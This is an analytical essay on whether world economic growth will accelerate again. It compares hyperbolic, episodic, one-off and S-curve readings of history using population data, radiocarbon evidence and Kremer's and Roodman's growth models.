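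The history of computing gives this forecast some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones on the subject. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US growth has stayed at around 2% a year. So even a huge improvement in a widely used technology need not raise growth above its usual rate.

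But the one-off hypothesis predicts only weakly against acceleration. Even if one past change had its own particular causes, another could happen for different reasons. Garfinkel points to countries such as South Korea, where growth surged after something had held it back for a long time. If the whole world economy faced an obstacle before 1700 that few people at the time could have identified, it may face another one now. Under the one-off hypothesis, the past trend is not a reason to expect acceleration, so the question depends on other evidence.

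The S-curve hypothesis goes further, predicting that growth will fall towards zero. One commenter on Garfinkel's essay suggests that the number of transformative innovations is finite and that people discovered most of them in the past 200 years, so growth would fade as the rest run out. In the same discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes explains that this could happen because each improvement has diminishing returns. For example, the first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain the most, and the gains end when every farm has one. Growth looks exponential when new improvements follow each other quickly, and it stalls when they are far apart.

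An S-curve strongly predicts the direction of growth, since it rules out a lasting acceleration. It gives little information about dates, because the ceiling is hard to estimate. In the simplest S-curve, the growth rate falls in a straight line as output rises toward its ceiling. As a rough illustration, applying this to Roodman's figures for the 1960s (5.0% growth) and the 2010s (3.6%) puts the ceiling at about $200 trillion, just under three times GWP in 2019. But growth in the 1980s was 3.1%, so the same calculation starting from that decade gives no ceiling.

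Garfinkel describes a common account of history as a series of S-curves, in which growth slowed during each earlier era until a breakthrough allowed it to surge. On that account, slowing growth could be followed by another jump as easily as by permanent stagnation.

### Another jump at some time

If we are sure that growth was episodic but know nothing about what causes the jumps, Garfinkel's outside view is to ask how likely growth is to jump at least once more, given that it has already jumped twice. He thinks the probability should be above 50%, though the exact figure depends on the prior. Davidson describes a similar approach as an "ignorance perspective", in which we may not trust any detailed explanation of past growth but know that growth has sped up a great deal.

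Laplace's rule shows how one might get such a figure. It estimates the chance that the next trial will succeed as

(successes + 1)/(trials + 2)

The added numbers keep the estimate away from 0% and 100% when there are few trials. Hunting and farming both ended in a jump, so if each completed era counts as a trial, the chance that the industrial era will do the same is 3/4.

However, that 75% is the chance of another jump at any time in the future. If the jump were equally likely to come at any time in the next 10,000 years, its chance of coming in the next 50 would be under 0.4%. If it were equally likely to come at any point in the next four doublings of output, its chance of coming within the first two, which would take about 47 years at 3% growth, would be over 37%. Both assumptions are consistent with the 75%, but they would have very different implications for AI timelines.

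### A chance per year or per doubling?

To predict when growth will next jump, one must decide whether the chance of a jump depends on how much time passes or on how much the economy grows. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, also commenting on Garfinkel's essay, argues that accelerations happen more or less at random, on a timescale set by how fast the economy is growing, so each doubling of output brings a significant chance of one. The alternative is to assume a constant chance per year. Another commenter attributes this assumption to Garfinkel's regressions, which give early and late years the same weight, though Garfinkel doesn't propose it as a way to forecast.

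The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of these authors. It applies Laplace's rule to the period since 10,000 BCE, which contains two jumps, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Those 12,000 years make 240 periods of 50 years, so a constant chance per year gives

(2 + 1)/(240 + 2) ≈ 1.2% for the next 50 years

Over the same period, GWP grew about 46,000-fold, which is 15.5 doublings, or 7.75 pairs of doublings. A constant chance per doubling gives

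(2 + 1)/(7.75 + 2) ≈ 31% for the next two doublings

The same two events therefore imply about 1% or about 30% for almost the same length of time. One can question the number of jumps, since farming began right at the start of the record and some readings recognise only the Industrial Revolution. Changing the count makes much less difference than changing the unit:

| Jumps counted | Next 50 years, constant chance per year | Next two doublings, constant chance per doubling |
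|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.2% | 31% |
| One | 0.8% | 21% |
| None | 0.4% | 10% |

The last row shows that the rule would give 10% for the next two doublings even if history contained no jumps, so about a third of the 31% comes from the rule itself rather than from past accelerations.

One good reason to prefer the estimate based on doublings is that the yearly estimate depends almost entirely on where the record starts. Starting it two million years ago, with the same two jumps, cuts the yearly estimate from 1.2% to less than 0.01%. The estimate based on doublings falls only from 31% to 20%, because the hunting era adds few doublings.

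The other reason is the spacing of the jumps. In Hanson's data, the hunting era lasted about 300 times as long as the farming era. If the chance of a jump were the same every year, the probability of the second wait being that much shorter than the first would be about 1 in 300. But the two eras contained almost the same number of doublings. The argument isn't conclusive, because the hunting figures are very uncertain. If that era began 200,000 years ago, which *Phase transitions and AGI* considers possible, the probability rises to about 1 in 30.

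Counting doublings also gives recent history more weight, which weakens the prediction of acceleration. The half-century since 1970 is less than half a percent of the 12,000 years, but it contains about 15% of the doublings, and growth did not accelerate in any of them. Christiano accepts that decades of slow growth should make us think continued slow growth is more likely. His answer to whether historical extrapolation supports an imminent takeoff is "maybe, maybe not".

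Ege Erdil made a more careful estimate in Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay for a forecasting contest. He took the lengths of the hunting and farming eras from Hanson, assumed that the industrial era had already lasted ten doublings, and treated the chance of a jump per doubling as constant but unknown. He got about a 14% chance of a jump within the next two doublings. This is lower than 31% partly because he included the doublings of the hunting era and because his starting assumption adds less to the count of jumps than Laplace's rule does. When he allowed for a higher chance of very long eras, the expected wait was even longer.

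Some of Erdil's readers objected that two transitions are too few to extrapolate from and may have little in common besides the name. He replied that any forecast needs some model, and that expecting present growth to continue is also an assumption. This is a fair defence of making an estimate, but not a reason to be confident in it. Roughly 15% to 30% over two doublings seems a reasonable summary of the approach, if doublings are the right unit.

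Even then, the date depends on future growth. Two doublings take 47 years at 3% growth but 70 years at 2%. In Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson argues that the world's population will probably peak in about thirty years and then shrink, and that innovation could stop for centuries unless cheap human-level AI arrives first. Laplace's rule gives about a 17% chance of a jump within one more doubling of output. If output then stopped growing, the chance would stay at about 17% however many centuries passed.

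The table separates Hanson's version of the episodic hypothesis from the general one, because only his includes assumptions about timing and speed.

| Hypothesis | Strength of prediction | Information about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, with the trend resuming | Strong, for explosive growth | 2040s to 2070s with B at 0.55, but much later if B is small |
| Episodic, with Hanson's regularities | Fairly strong, for a jump to doubling times of weeks to a few years | Half of the sample dates fall between 2032 and 2075 |
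| Episodic in general | Weak, for another jump of unknown size | About 15–30% over two doublings, or about 1% over 50 years if the chance is constant per year |
| One-off transition | Weak, against acceleration | None |
| S-curve | Strong, against lasting acceleration | Almost none, because the ceiling is unknown |

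## Does the evidence from before the Industrial Revolution favour one reading?

The evidence from before the Industrial Revolution favours one reading only weakly. It counts against the strict version of the hyperbolic hypothesis, in which B is 1, but it can't distinguish a slow, noisy acceleration from roughly steady growth that later jumped.

Nobody disputes that growth rose after about 1700. The readings differ on whether it had already accelerated between early farming and then, so evidence from this period can distinguish between them.

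### One jump is enough to make B positive

Estimating B from the whole of history can't answer that question. Garfinkel gives the example of a dataset with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards. A regression on this data will give a B significantly above 0, because the years of fast growth are also the years when the economy is large.

A single jump in the growth rate can even produce a B of 1. Suppose that population grew by 0.05% a year while it was typically around 100 million, and by 1% a year once it was typically around 2 billion. Population and its growth rate have both risen 20-fold, so a line through the two groups gives a B of exactly 1, although growth was exponential within each period. This is why Garfinkel thinks people have read too much into Kremer's estimate of about 1.

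Roodman replies that a wrong model's errors will show a pattern. If growth jumped once, a hyperbola will be too high for long stretches and too low for others, so neighbouring errors will be similar. Kremer checked his errors for this pattern, but Garfinkel's example does not take errors into account. Roodman also complains that most writers on growth history, including Garfinkel, never state what errors their models allow. Without that, any curve can be said to fit, because any gap between the curve and the data can be counted as error.

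This is a fair point about method, but it isn't enough to support the smooth trend. Roodman's own model fails the test for independent errors, and he concedes that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". He also gives significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

### Where the ancient figures come from

Most long-run series come from a few sources. For population from 10,000 BCE to 1900, Kremer relied on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and Roodman uses their figures too. For earlier dates, both use three figures that Edward Deevey published in 1960. Deevey calculated his figure of one million people in 300,000 BCE by multiplying an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres by an assumed density of 0.012 people per square kilometre.

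Roodman doubts that the newer figures in Hanson (2000) are any better. One comes from genetic evidence of a population bottleneck two million years ago, which indicates how many people of the time were ancestors of modern humans, not how many were alive. Another, half a million people, seems to result from an arithmetic error, because the area and density it is based on multiply to 9.65 million.

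Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is limited evidence that they are accurate, because researchers copied and adjusted each other's figures. They added evidence from ancient censuses and from the population densities that different kinds of farming could support. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023), a review of the main datasets, describes the method behind one that starts in 400 BCE as "educated guess-work".

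Estimates of output are no more reliable. The economist Angus Maddison estimated GWP for 1 CE, 1000 and 1500, but not for any earlier year. Roodman assumes an income of $400 a person in 10,000 BCE, and Maddison's figure for 1 CE is only $467, so nearly all the growth in GWP over those ten thousand years comes from growth in estimated population. Between Maddison's dates, Roodman assumes that average income rises and falls with population. This probably moves income in the wrong direction after the Black Death. Average income in his series falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although Europeans are thought to have become richer after the plague.

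DeLong instead estimated early incomes from population growth. Between the early 19th century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he applied this relationship as far back as one million BCE. Roodman objects that the relationship comes from an era when people were escaping subsistence and may not hold for eras when they were stuck there. Maddison later estimated that income per person fell slightly between 1 and 1000 CE, from $467 to $453, whereas DeLong's method has it rising from $404 to $494. DeLong's method also builds part of the pattern into the data, because it automatically counts a faster-growing population as richer.

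Newer sources have not replaced these figures. The Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, has revised the income estimates for Western Europe, but the updates Roodman consulted contain no world totals. HYDE, a database of past population and land use described by Klein Goldewijk (2017), has evenly spaced figures back to 10,000 BCE, but Roodman sees no sign that it adds new information about ancient populations. It seems mainly to fill gaps between older estimates, and if a model is fitted to the filled-in values as though they were observations, its results will look more certain than they should.

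Roodman uses HYDE's error margins for population, which are ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. HYDE's compilers attach no probabilities to these ranges, and the range for 10,000 BCE can't be literal, since it would allow a population of zero.

### What a 75% error does

Errors of this size barely change the date of the growth explosion Roodman projects, but they strongly affect the choice between the readings. The rough calculation below applies HYDE's error margin for 1 CE to Roodman's GWP figure for that year and leaves his figures for 10,000 BCE and 1500 unchanged.

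| GWP in 1 CE | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE–1 CE | Growth per year, 1–1500 CE | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% lower ($20 billion) | 0.025% | 0.18% | 7 times |
| As estimated ($78 billion) | 0.039% | 0.084% | 2.2 times |
| 75% higher ($137 billion) | 0.044% | 0.046% | Almost none |

A mistake in one figure, within its stated margin, is enough to remove the acceleration or to triple it.

Christiano, who is more sympathetic to continuous acceleration than Garfinkel is, makes a similar calculation. If population grew five-fold between 1 and 1700 CE, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in that earlier period. The usual estimates imply that it grew only about 40-fold, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for 1 CE is too low, and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold, and the remaining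 gap is small enough to be another error. Christiano provisionally accepts that the data from 1 to 1500 CE can't show whether growth had accelerated.

### Garfinkel's regressions

Garfinkel estimated B from population figures starting in 10,000 BCE, adding later observations one at a time to see when B became clearly positive. The answer depends on how much weight each observation gets:

| Version | Is B clearly above 0 before the Industrial Revolution? |
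|---|---|
| All observations count equally | No, not until about 1750 |
| Long intervals count for more | Yes, for most of the period, though B is below 1 |
| Long intervals count for more, without 10,000–5000 BCE | No, not until roughly the Industrial Revolution |

The result in the second row comes mostly from one observation, the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Growth was far slower then than in the next five thousand years, and the interval is weighted heavily because it is so long, which raises B. The increase in growth also roughly coincides with the beginning of farming, when the episodic hypothesis predicts a jump. The weighted result is therefore no better evidence for a continuous trend than for two separate eras.

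Garfinkel also fitted curves directly to the population figures. An exponential curve fits the figures from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution better than a hyperbola with B = 1 does. Both fit about equally badly once the figure for 10,000 BCE is included.

Roodman objects that the test should be whether B is above 0, not whether it is 1. Garfinkel agrees; he had begun with B = 1 and only partly revised the document. With data up to 1700 and equal weights, his confidence interval for B runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, which rules out 1 but not 0.2 or 0.4. Starting from 3% growth today, output would become infinite in 67 years if B is 0.5, and never if B is 0 or less. The pre-industrial data are compatible with both outcomes.

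The interval is not very reliable. Garfinkel assumed normally distributed errors, so Roodman's criticism of Kremer's method also applies to his analysis. He accepts that a better error model might change the result, but with data this poor he would not give much weight to any finding that depends on such choices.

Christiano thinks this period deserves less attention than Garfinkel gives it. He argues that if growth depends on size, the periods before 10,000 BCE, from 10,000 BCE to 1500, and since 1500 are about equally informative. He estimates that changes within the middle period make up perhaps a sixth of all the evidence, and a third of the evidence on whether growth accelerated continuously or was a series of exponentials. The data since 1500 are the most reliable, and they show growth rising over several centuries, which three exponentials fit very badly.

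Garfinkel replies that a transition lasting a few hundred years doesn't have to look like a sum of exponentials, especially when new methods spread unevenly around the world. Estimates for 1500 to 1800 are still guesses for most countries. Much of the rise in population probably also came from an ecological accident, the spread of maize, potatoes and other crops from the Americas to the rest of the world at the start of that period. He is right that a gradual rise after 1500 fits both a slow transition and a continuing trend. But the slow-transition reading is hard to refute if the transition can take any shape over three or four centuries.

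### Newer curves for world population

Recent fits to the population record disagree about its shape before 1700. Yakovenko, in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds exponential growth until about 3000 BCE, then mild acceleration, then a change of regime around 1693. In his equation, the growth rate is a constant plus an amount proportional to population. His parameters imply that growth rose from about 0.036% a year in 10,000 BCE to 0.09% in 1693 while population rose about 130-fold, which corresponds to an average B of about 0.2. Growth then jumps to about 0.39% at the change of regime.

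His result therefore partly supports two readings. Growth accelerated before 1700, as the broad hyperbolic hypothesis requires, but so slowly that the earlier curve would not have reached infinity until 3130. The faster curve after 1693 requires a separate transition. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) also finds that the simple hyperbola describes only a short period, from about 1680 to 1966.

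*Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025) instead fits the episodic reading. It describes exponential growth that became 4.6 times faster around 4700 BCE, followed by a plateau of 190 to 200 million people from 100 BCE to 500 CE. Yakovenko's curve shows no such jump, but his ancient figures come from HYDE, so the early part of his curve may be smooth because of how HYDE's compilers filled gaps in the data.

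### Radiocarbon evidence

Archaeologists can study past population without these compilations by radiocarbon dating the charcoal, bones and other remains that people left behind. A century with more dated remains probably had more people, so researchers add up the dates for a region, often correct for the decay of older remains, and treat the resulting curve as a measure of relative population.

Garfinkel looked at published curves of this kind. Most show a large, concentrated burst of growth, which the researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming, and in many of them population then stays flat or declines. Over the few thousand years around a burst, population grew about as fast as it is usually estimated to have grown from 1 to 1500 CE. This fits poorly with the hyperbolic hypothesis, which predicts faster growth in the later period because the population was much larger.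 However, Garfinkel worked from the graphs in the papers and did no statistical analysis of his own. He thinks there is about a one in three chance that the curves provide almost no evidence about which reading is right.

Christiano is more doubtful. Farming changed how people lived, which may have changed how many datable remains they left. He also fitted various models of continuous but random growth, and found that single runs often contain bursts like these. The bursts don't follow any one invention, and in most regions some farming came before them. Garfinkel isn't sure that "intensive agriculture" means anything more than the moment when population took off.

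Cemetery data provide a partial check on the first doubt. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared radiocarbon dates with the proportion of young skeletons in prehistoric European cemeteries, a measure of fertility. Both indicated faster population growth after farming arrived, and the two were significantly correlated. So radiocarbon dates seem to track population growth in the kind of transition that worries Christiano, at least in Europe.

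Other studies find steadier growth. Silva and Vander Linden (2017), in *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C*, combined dates from Europe and the Near East and found nearly continuous exponential growth of 0.03–0.04% a year, with no lasting break when farming spread. *A model of long-term population growth* (2024), which summarises three decades of archaeology, reports exponential-like growth on nearly every continent, among both foragers and farmers, but with recessions and plateaus, some lasting millennia. In northern China, according to *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* (2024), the number of Neolithic sites grew at a "quasi-exponential" rate, but radiocarbon dates from part of the region suggest that population fell between about 5400 and 4400 BCE and again between 2800 and 2300 BCE.

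Long stretches of interrupted exponential growth before 1700 fit the one-off transition hypothesis better than the hyperbolic one. They are also a problem for Hanson's model, in which the farming economy grew more than 200 times as fast as the hunting economy. If foragers and farmers grew at similar rates over the past ten thousand years, the model's first jump, from hunting to farming, may have happened earlier or been much smaller.

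The best archaeological support for the hyperbolic hypothesis comes from Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*. They built radiocarbon curves for eight regions and examined periods of uninterrupted population growth. In nearly all of these periods, growth first sped up as population increased and then slowed. They attribute the slowdown to competition for resources. Foragers and farmers showed the same pattern, and they think the industrial era repeated it, this time powered by fossil fuels.

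This is the feedback from population to growth that Kremer's theory requires. But the waves lasted only 365 years on average, so the study supports the feedback but not a single accelerating trend. The method may also have produced some of the pattern. A stretch of uninterrupted growth starts and ends where the growth rate is close to zero, so the rate has to rise and fall in between. Lima and colleagues smoothed the data with a 200-year moving average, which can also turn random fluctuations into waves a few centuries long.

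Their dates for each region's main upward shift range from about 10,400 years ago in the Middle East to 6,400 in Europe, 4,500 in South America and 2,300 in Australia. If every region jumped once, at its own time, the world total could accelerate gradually even though no region followed a hyperbola. Regional jumps are therefore compatible with a gradual world trend, which would not show that the same process was at work everywhere. Roodman considered fitting his model to separate regions, which had little contact before 1500 and could have served as independent tests. He found the series for Africa and the Americas too short and uncertain, and Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that using it alone changes little.

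### The historians' case for a distinct transition

Most prominent economic historians, as far as Garfinkel can tell, think the Industrial Revolution changed how growth worked. Robert Allen argues that expanding trade made English wages unusually high, while England also had unusually cheap coal. In his account, this combination made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines, and work in trade and manufacturing encouraged literacy and numeracy. Growth came to depend on innovation instead of trade, and then spread to other countries. Joel Mokyr emphasises "the growth of useful knowledge", which Garfinkel thinks mattered far more after the Industrial Revolution than before it.

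Energy gives this account a physical basis. Before fossil fuels, almost all the energy for making or moving things came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water helped, but nobody could store their energy or send it far from the mill. Fertile land was also limited, so doubling workers and tools didn't double the harvest. These limits amount to a soft ceiling on growth that coal later removed. Christiano objects that growth was already rising well before coal mattered much. Garfinkel agrees that coal had little effect on world growth before the 19th century. On his account, an earlier boom brought England to a tipping point, and fossil fuels then kept growth going.

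English records provide the most detailed evidence on timing. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870, allowing for the effect of plagues on wages. They find no productivity growth before about 1600, modest growth for the next two centuries and faster growth in the 19th century. More than three centuries without growth favour a distinct transition, although one that began well before the steam engine. But England was a small part of the world, and under the hyperbolic hypothesis, productivity before 1600 would have grown so slowly that the growth might not show up in one country's records.

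Total output can also hide progress in a small sector. Howes points out that a spectacular improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have affected it, because most of the economy was farming. The same wages can suggest either a late jump or a long, gradual rise in living standards, depending on which goods are used to value them. Howes cites a comparison of English workers' pay by the economic historian Gregory Clark. Living standards passed their medieval peak only in the 19th century if pay is measured by what a farm labourer of the time bought, but they improved steadily from about 1500 if it is measured by what a middle-class American buys today.

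### Britain, China and noise

The location of the Industrial Revolution is a more direct problem for the hyperbolic hypothesis. In Kremer's theory, more people produce more ideas. China had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain and comparable technology, yet historians typically find little technological progress there while Britain was industrialising. Garfinkel cites estimates that China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and that its income per person fell by about a quarter. China's population did grow rapidly, but mainly because of new crops, more farmland and larger markets.

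China also had earlier surges that faded. On McEvedy and Jones's figures, its population doubled between 1000 and 1200, which is about 0.35% growth a year. Europe's grew by around 50% between 1500 and 1700, or 0.2% a year, so its growth just before industrialisation was not clearly exceptional. Christiano puts Europe's population growth at about 60% between 1000 and 1500 and another 60% in the next two centuries, which he reads as acceleration rather than a surge about to fade. Garfinkel answers that some of the medieval growth was recovery from an earlier collapse, and that later growth had to make up for famine and the Black Death.

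Defenders of the hyperbolic hypothesis can treat all of this as noise. One commenter on Garfinkel's essay suggests that the underlying trend may be right and that historians have explained one large departure from it. The timing of electricity and computers also depended on accidents, yet overall growth since the Industrial Revolution has been steady. Christiano thinks that if Europe had not industrialised, China might well have been innovating and growing quickly again within 500 years, or failing that within 1,000. Roodman adds that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology. A larger population tries out more of these too, so Britain's institutions need not be a separate cause.

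These replies show that Britain's lead doesn't refute the hypothesis, though it remains somewhat surprising. If a country's chance of industrialising first were proportional to its population, Britain would beat China about one time in 30. The odds are much better if ideas moved freely around Europe, because China should then be compared with Europe as a whole.

Christiano guesses that Roodman's model, started in 1000 CE, would leave the date of the Industrial Revolution uncertain by 500 to 1,000 years. He expects the uncertainty to be about as long as output takes to double, so today it would be decades rather than centuries. He also thinks the model understates the uncertainty, because it treats doublings as independent when one stagnant doubling makes another more likely. A trend with this much noise is consistent with Britain's lead, China's surges and a thousand years of slow growth.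 But it would also be consistent with most other histories, so its fit with the actual one is only weak evidence for it.

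## Does growth theory give a reason to expect acceleration?

Growth theory gives a good explanation for why growth accelerated in the past, but it also implies that the acceleration should stop once rising incomes no longer lead people to have more children. Whether it resumes depends on whether something else can substitute for population growth.

Theory matters because many different curves fit the ancient data. A known mechanism that makes larger economies grow faster would make a hyperbolic trend more believable than the data alone do. It would also help to show whether the slowdown of the past half-century has paused that trend or ended it.

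### The loop between ideas and people

Economists call ideas non-rival because any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a physical object such as a plough. Inventing something costs the same however many people use it. So if each person has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population will produce more inventions, and everyone can benefit from all of them.

In a poor world, better technology also increases the population, because it produces more food and so more children survive. More people then find more ideas, which raise output again.

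Davidson explains why this loop can make growth speed up. If the world doubled its workers and factories, it could run a second copy of everything, so output would double without any new ideas. If technology improved as well, output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

Limited farmland works against the loop, because a larger population has less land per person and so produces less per person. Growth therefore accelerates only if extra people produce enough new ideas to make up for the crowding.

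An older theory holds that crowding causes progress. Ester Boserup argued that people adopt new methods when the old ones can no longer feed them, and in 1988 Ronald Lee built this idea into a model of population growth. Kremer objects that people should then have put less effort into inventing as they became richer. But over most of history, income and the rate of invention rose together.

Kremer also tested his mechanism on societies that had no contact with each other and so could not share ideas. Davidson reports that ranking five isolated regions by their technology in 1500 gives exactly the same order as ranking them by their population in 10,000 BCE, a match that would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But larger regions also tend to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not be the whole explanation. The test is also about whether more people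 find more ideas, which could be true even if the effect were too weak to make growth accelerate.

The theory does not imply that populous countries innovate more today. Belgium, for example, uses technology from all over the world, so the size of its own population hardly matters. Kremer also allows that poor people may have less chance to invent things, which could help explain why China and India produced relatively little new technology despite their size. Population and technology still reinforce each other over long periods, because in his model population grows in response to better technology, without making people poorer.

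### Kremer's result, step by step

Kremer starts with an equation for output in which the amount of land never changes:

Y = A · P^α

Y is output, A is the level of technology and P is population. The exponent α is below 1 because of crowding. If α is 2/3, doubling the population raises output by only 59%, so income per person falls by 21%.

He then assumes that income per person always returns to a subsistence level. If people have more than that, the population grows until they don't. Writing m for subsistence income, this means that Y/P = m, and so

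A = m · P^(1−α)

With α at 2/3, supporting 1% more people takes about 0.33% better technology. Population therefore grows three times as fast as technology.

The last ingredient is an equation for how quickly technology improves:

dA/dt = a · P^b · A^c

- a measures how inventive each person is.
- b measures the effect of having more people. If b is 1, twice as many people make twice as much progress. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work, and higher if they learn from each other.
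- c measures the effect of what people already know. If c is positive, existing ideas help people to find new ones. If c is negative, the easy discoveries come first and the rest get harder.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, a · P^b · A^(c−1). Replacing A with m · P^(1−α), and remembering that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, gives

growth rate of population = constant × P^(b − (1−c)(1−α))

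The exponent on P is the scale exponent, B. Output has the same exponent because output and population grow together when income per person is constant. Growth is hyperbolic if B is positive and slows if B is negative.

In Kremer's simplest version, b and c are both 1, so B is 1 and the growth rate is proportional to population. Lower values of c give a weaker effect:

| c | Effect of one person's research as technology improves | B, if α = 2/3 and b = 1 |
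|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds the same percentage | 1 |
| 0 | Adds the same absolute amount | 0.67 |
| −1 | Adds half as much each time technology doubles | 0.33 |
| −2.1 | Adds less than a quarter as much each time technology doubles | −0.03 |

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The value of −2.1 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared the number of researchers with the progress they made in various industries, products and firms. The number of researchers had risen greatly, while progress per researcher had fallen sharply. For example, doubling chip density at the usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper's figures for the US economy as a whole imply that c is about −2.1.

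Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on an earlier version of the study, questions whether this shows that ideas are "harder" to find. The conclusion depends on comparing the number of researchers with percentage improvements. A constant number of researchers might add the same absolute amount every year, which would be a shrinking percentage of a growing total. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but it matters less for Kremer's equation. In that equation, constant absolute gains correspond to c = 0, and at c = −2.1 even the absolute gains shrink.

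With c at −2.1, Kremer's model no longer produces hyperbolic growth. Supporting 1% more people takes 0.33% better technology, but in the long run 1% more people improve technology by only b/(1−c) per cent, which is 1/3.1, or 0.32%. Because this is not quite enough, growth slows very slightly as the population rises. A tenfold increase in population would lower the growth rate by about 7%, which nobody could distinguish from exponential growth in ancient data.

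This result is fragile, because B would be positive if land mattered a little less or research were a little more productive. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel similarly finds that Kremer's model may not predict hyperbolic growth if more recent data are used for one of its main parameters, and that the method of estimation matters.

The value of c for the ancient world is also unknown. The estimate of −2.1 describes American research between 1930 and 2015, and we have no particular reason to apply it to farmers in 3000 BCE. Kremer arrived at a c of 0.4 and a b of 1.2, a much more favourable combination, but he did so by combining modern growth rates with the finding that B had been about 1 for most of history. His values therefore show that his theory can fit both periods, but they aren't separate evidence that growth accelerated.

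Garfinkel also thinks the model probably exaggerates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. Farming societies grew partly by clearing more land, acquiring draught animals and spreading existing crops to new places. He thinks growth during much of the foraging era may have depended mainly on human evolution. If so, the population record is weaker evidence about the rate of invention than Kremer assumes.

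### Roodman's economy with more inputs

Roodman starts from similar assumptions but reaches a much stronger conclusion. In his model, the economy produces output from technology, capital (such as tools and buildings), people, skills and natural resources. All of these except resources grow when people reinvest output in them, and shrink through wear, death or forgetting. In his example, capital, people and skills each have an exponent of 0.3, which leaves 0.1 for resources.

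In this economy, output almost never grows steadily. It tends either to explode or to shrink towards nothing. Roodman illustrates this with two simulations that differ by only 0.3% in the initial amounts of capital, skills and technology. In one, output barely changes for a very long time and then explodes around 1800, while in the other the economy stays poor.

Strongly diminishing returns to research don't change this. In his example, an economy that stands still is unstable as long as c is above −9. His version of Bloom and colleagues' calculation, which measures research in units of output instead of skilled labour, puts c at about −3, above that threshold.

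Roodman sees the steady growth in standard economic models as something economists assume. In the usual textbook model, technology improves at a constant rate that the model doesn't explain, and the rest of the economy eventually settles into steady growth to match. If output can affect every major input, including technology, growth is no longer steady.

Davidson finds the same difficulty in theories that do try to explain technology. Most of them give steady growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value, which economists call a knife-edge condition. In the equation for technology above, a constant number of researchers produces steady growth only if c is exactly 1. If c were 1.01, technology would become infinite at a finite date, and if c were 0.99, the growth rate of technology would slowly fall towards zero.

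Some economists have tried to avoid the knife-edge. In a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, new firms keep entering the market and spread research more thinly, at just the rate needed to keep growth steady. Davidson doubts the model, partly because it requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, and partly because it implies that banning new firms would send output to infinity. He still takes it as a sign that some balancing force might exist.

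The fact that steady growth is hard to explain is a weak reason to expect it to end. The steady 2% growth of income per person in the richest countries is much better documented than anything in the ancient record. Theory gives us a reason not to treat this steady rate as a law of nature, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that growth has been steady.

### Land and people explain the disagreement

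Roodman and Kremer seem to disagree about how much diminishing returns matter, but their conditions for acceleration are really the same. If b is 1 and F is the combined share of the inputs that can't grow with output, growth accelerates when

c > 1 − 1/F

In Kremer's model, F is the share of land. Setting it to one third gives a threshold of −2, and −2.1 falls just short of it. Roodman's share of 0.1 gives a threshold of −9, and −2.1 and −3 are both well above it. The calculation below extends Roodman's condition to cases in which people, or people and skills, no longer respond to output. It assumes that research spending rises in proportion to output and ignores some small effects of technology on education.

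| Inputs that grow with output, besides technology | Share of the others (F) | Growth accelerates if c is above |
|---|---|---|
| People, with land's share at one third | 0.33 | −2 |
| People, capital and skills | 0.1 | −9 |
| Capital and skills | 0.4 | −1.5 |
| Capital | 0.7 | −0.4 |

For the ancient world, the disagreement is therefore about land's share of output. Kremer calls a share of one third generous, because landlords usually took less than half of a sharecropper's harvest and even very poor economies did some work besides farming. When he includes capital, he uses 0.1 as an example. With c at −2.1, growth accelerates for any share below 0.32, and with c at −3, for any share below 0.25. On balance, theory favours some acceleration before the Industrial Revolution, though a farming economy may well have been close to the threshold.

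For the modern world, the disagreement is about people. Roodman's example allows for falling birth rates by making technology reduce investment in children and increase investment in education. But more output still leads to more people, only less strongly. If population stops responding to output altogether, the threshold rises from −9 to −1.5, and his own estimate of −3 is then too low for growth to accelerate. His result is robust to diminishing returns only while people remain in the loop. (With the value of −0.5 that he uses in his simulations, growth would accelerate even without them.)

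### Theories of a single transition

Many economists who study very long-run growth have tried to explain the Industrial Revolution as a change from one kind of economy to another. Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's 2002 model has two ways of producing goods, one that needs land and one that doesn't. Technology improves at a constant rate in each, but at first only the land-based method is worth using, so population growth cancels out any gain in income. Eventually the other method becomes profitable and the economy shifts towards it. Land then stops holding back incomes, and growth settles at a higher rate.

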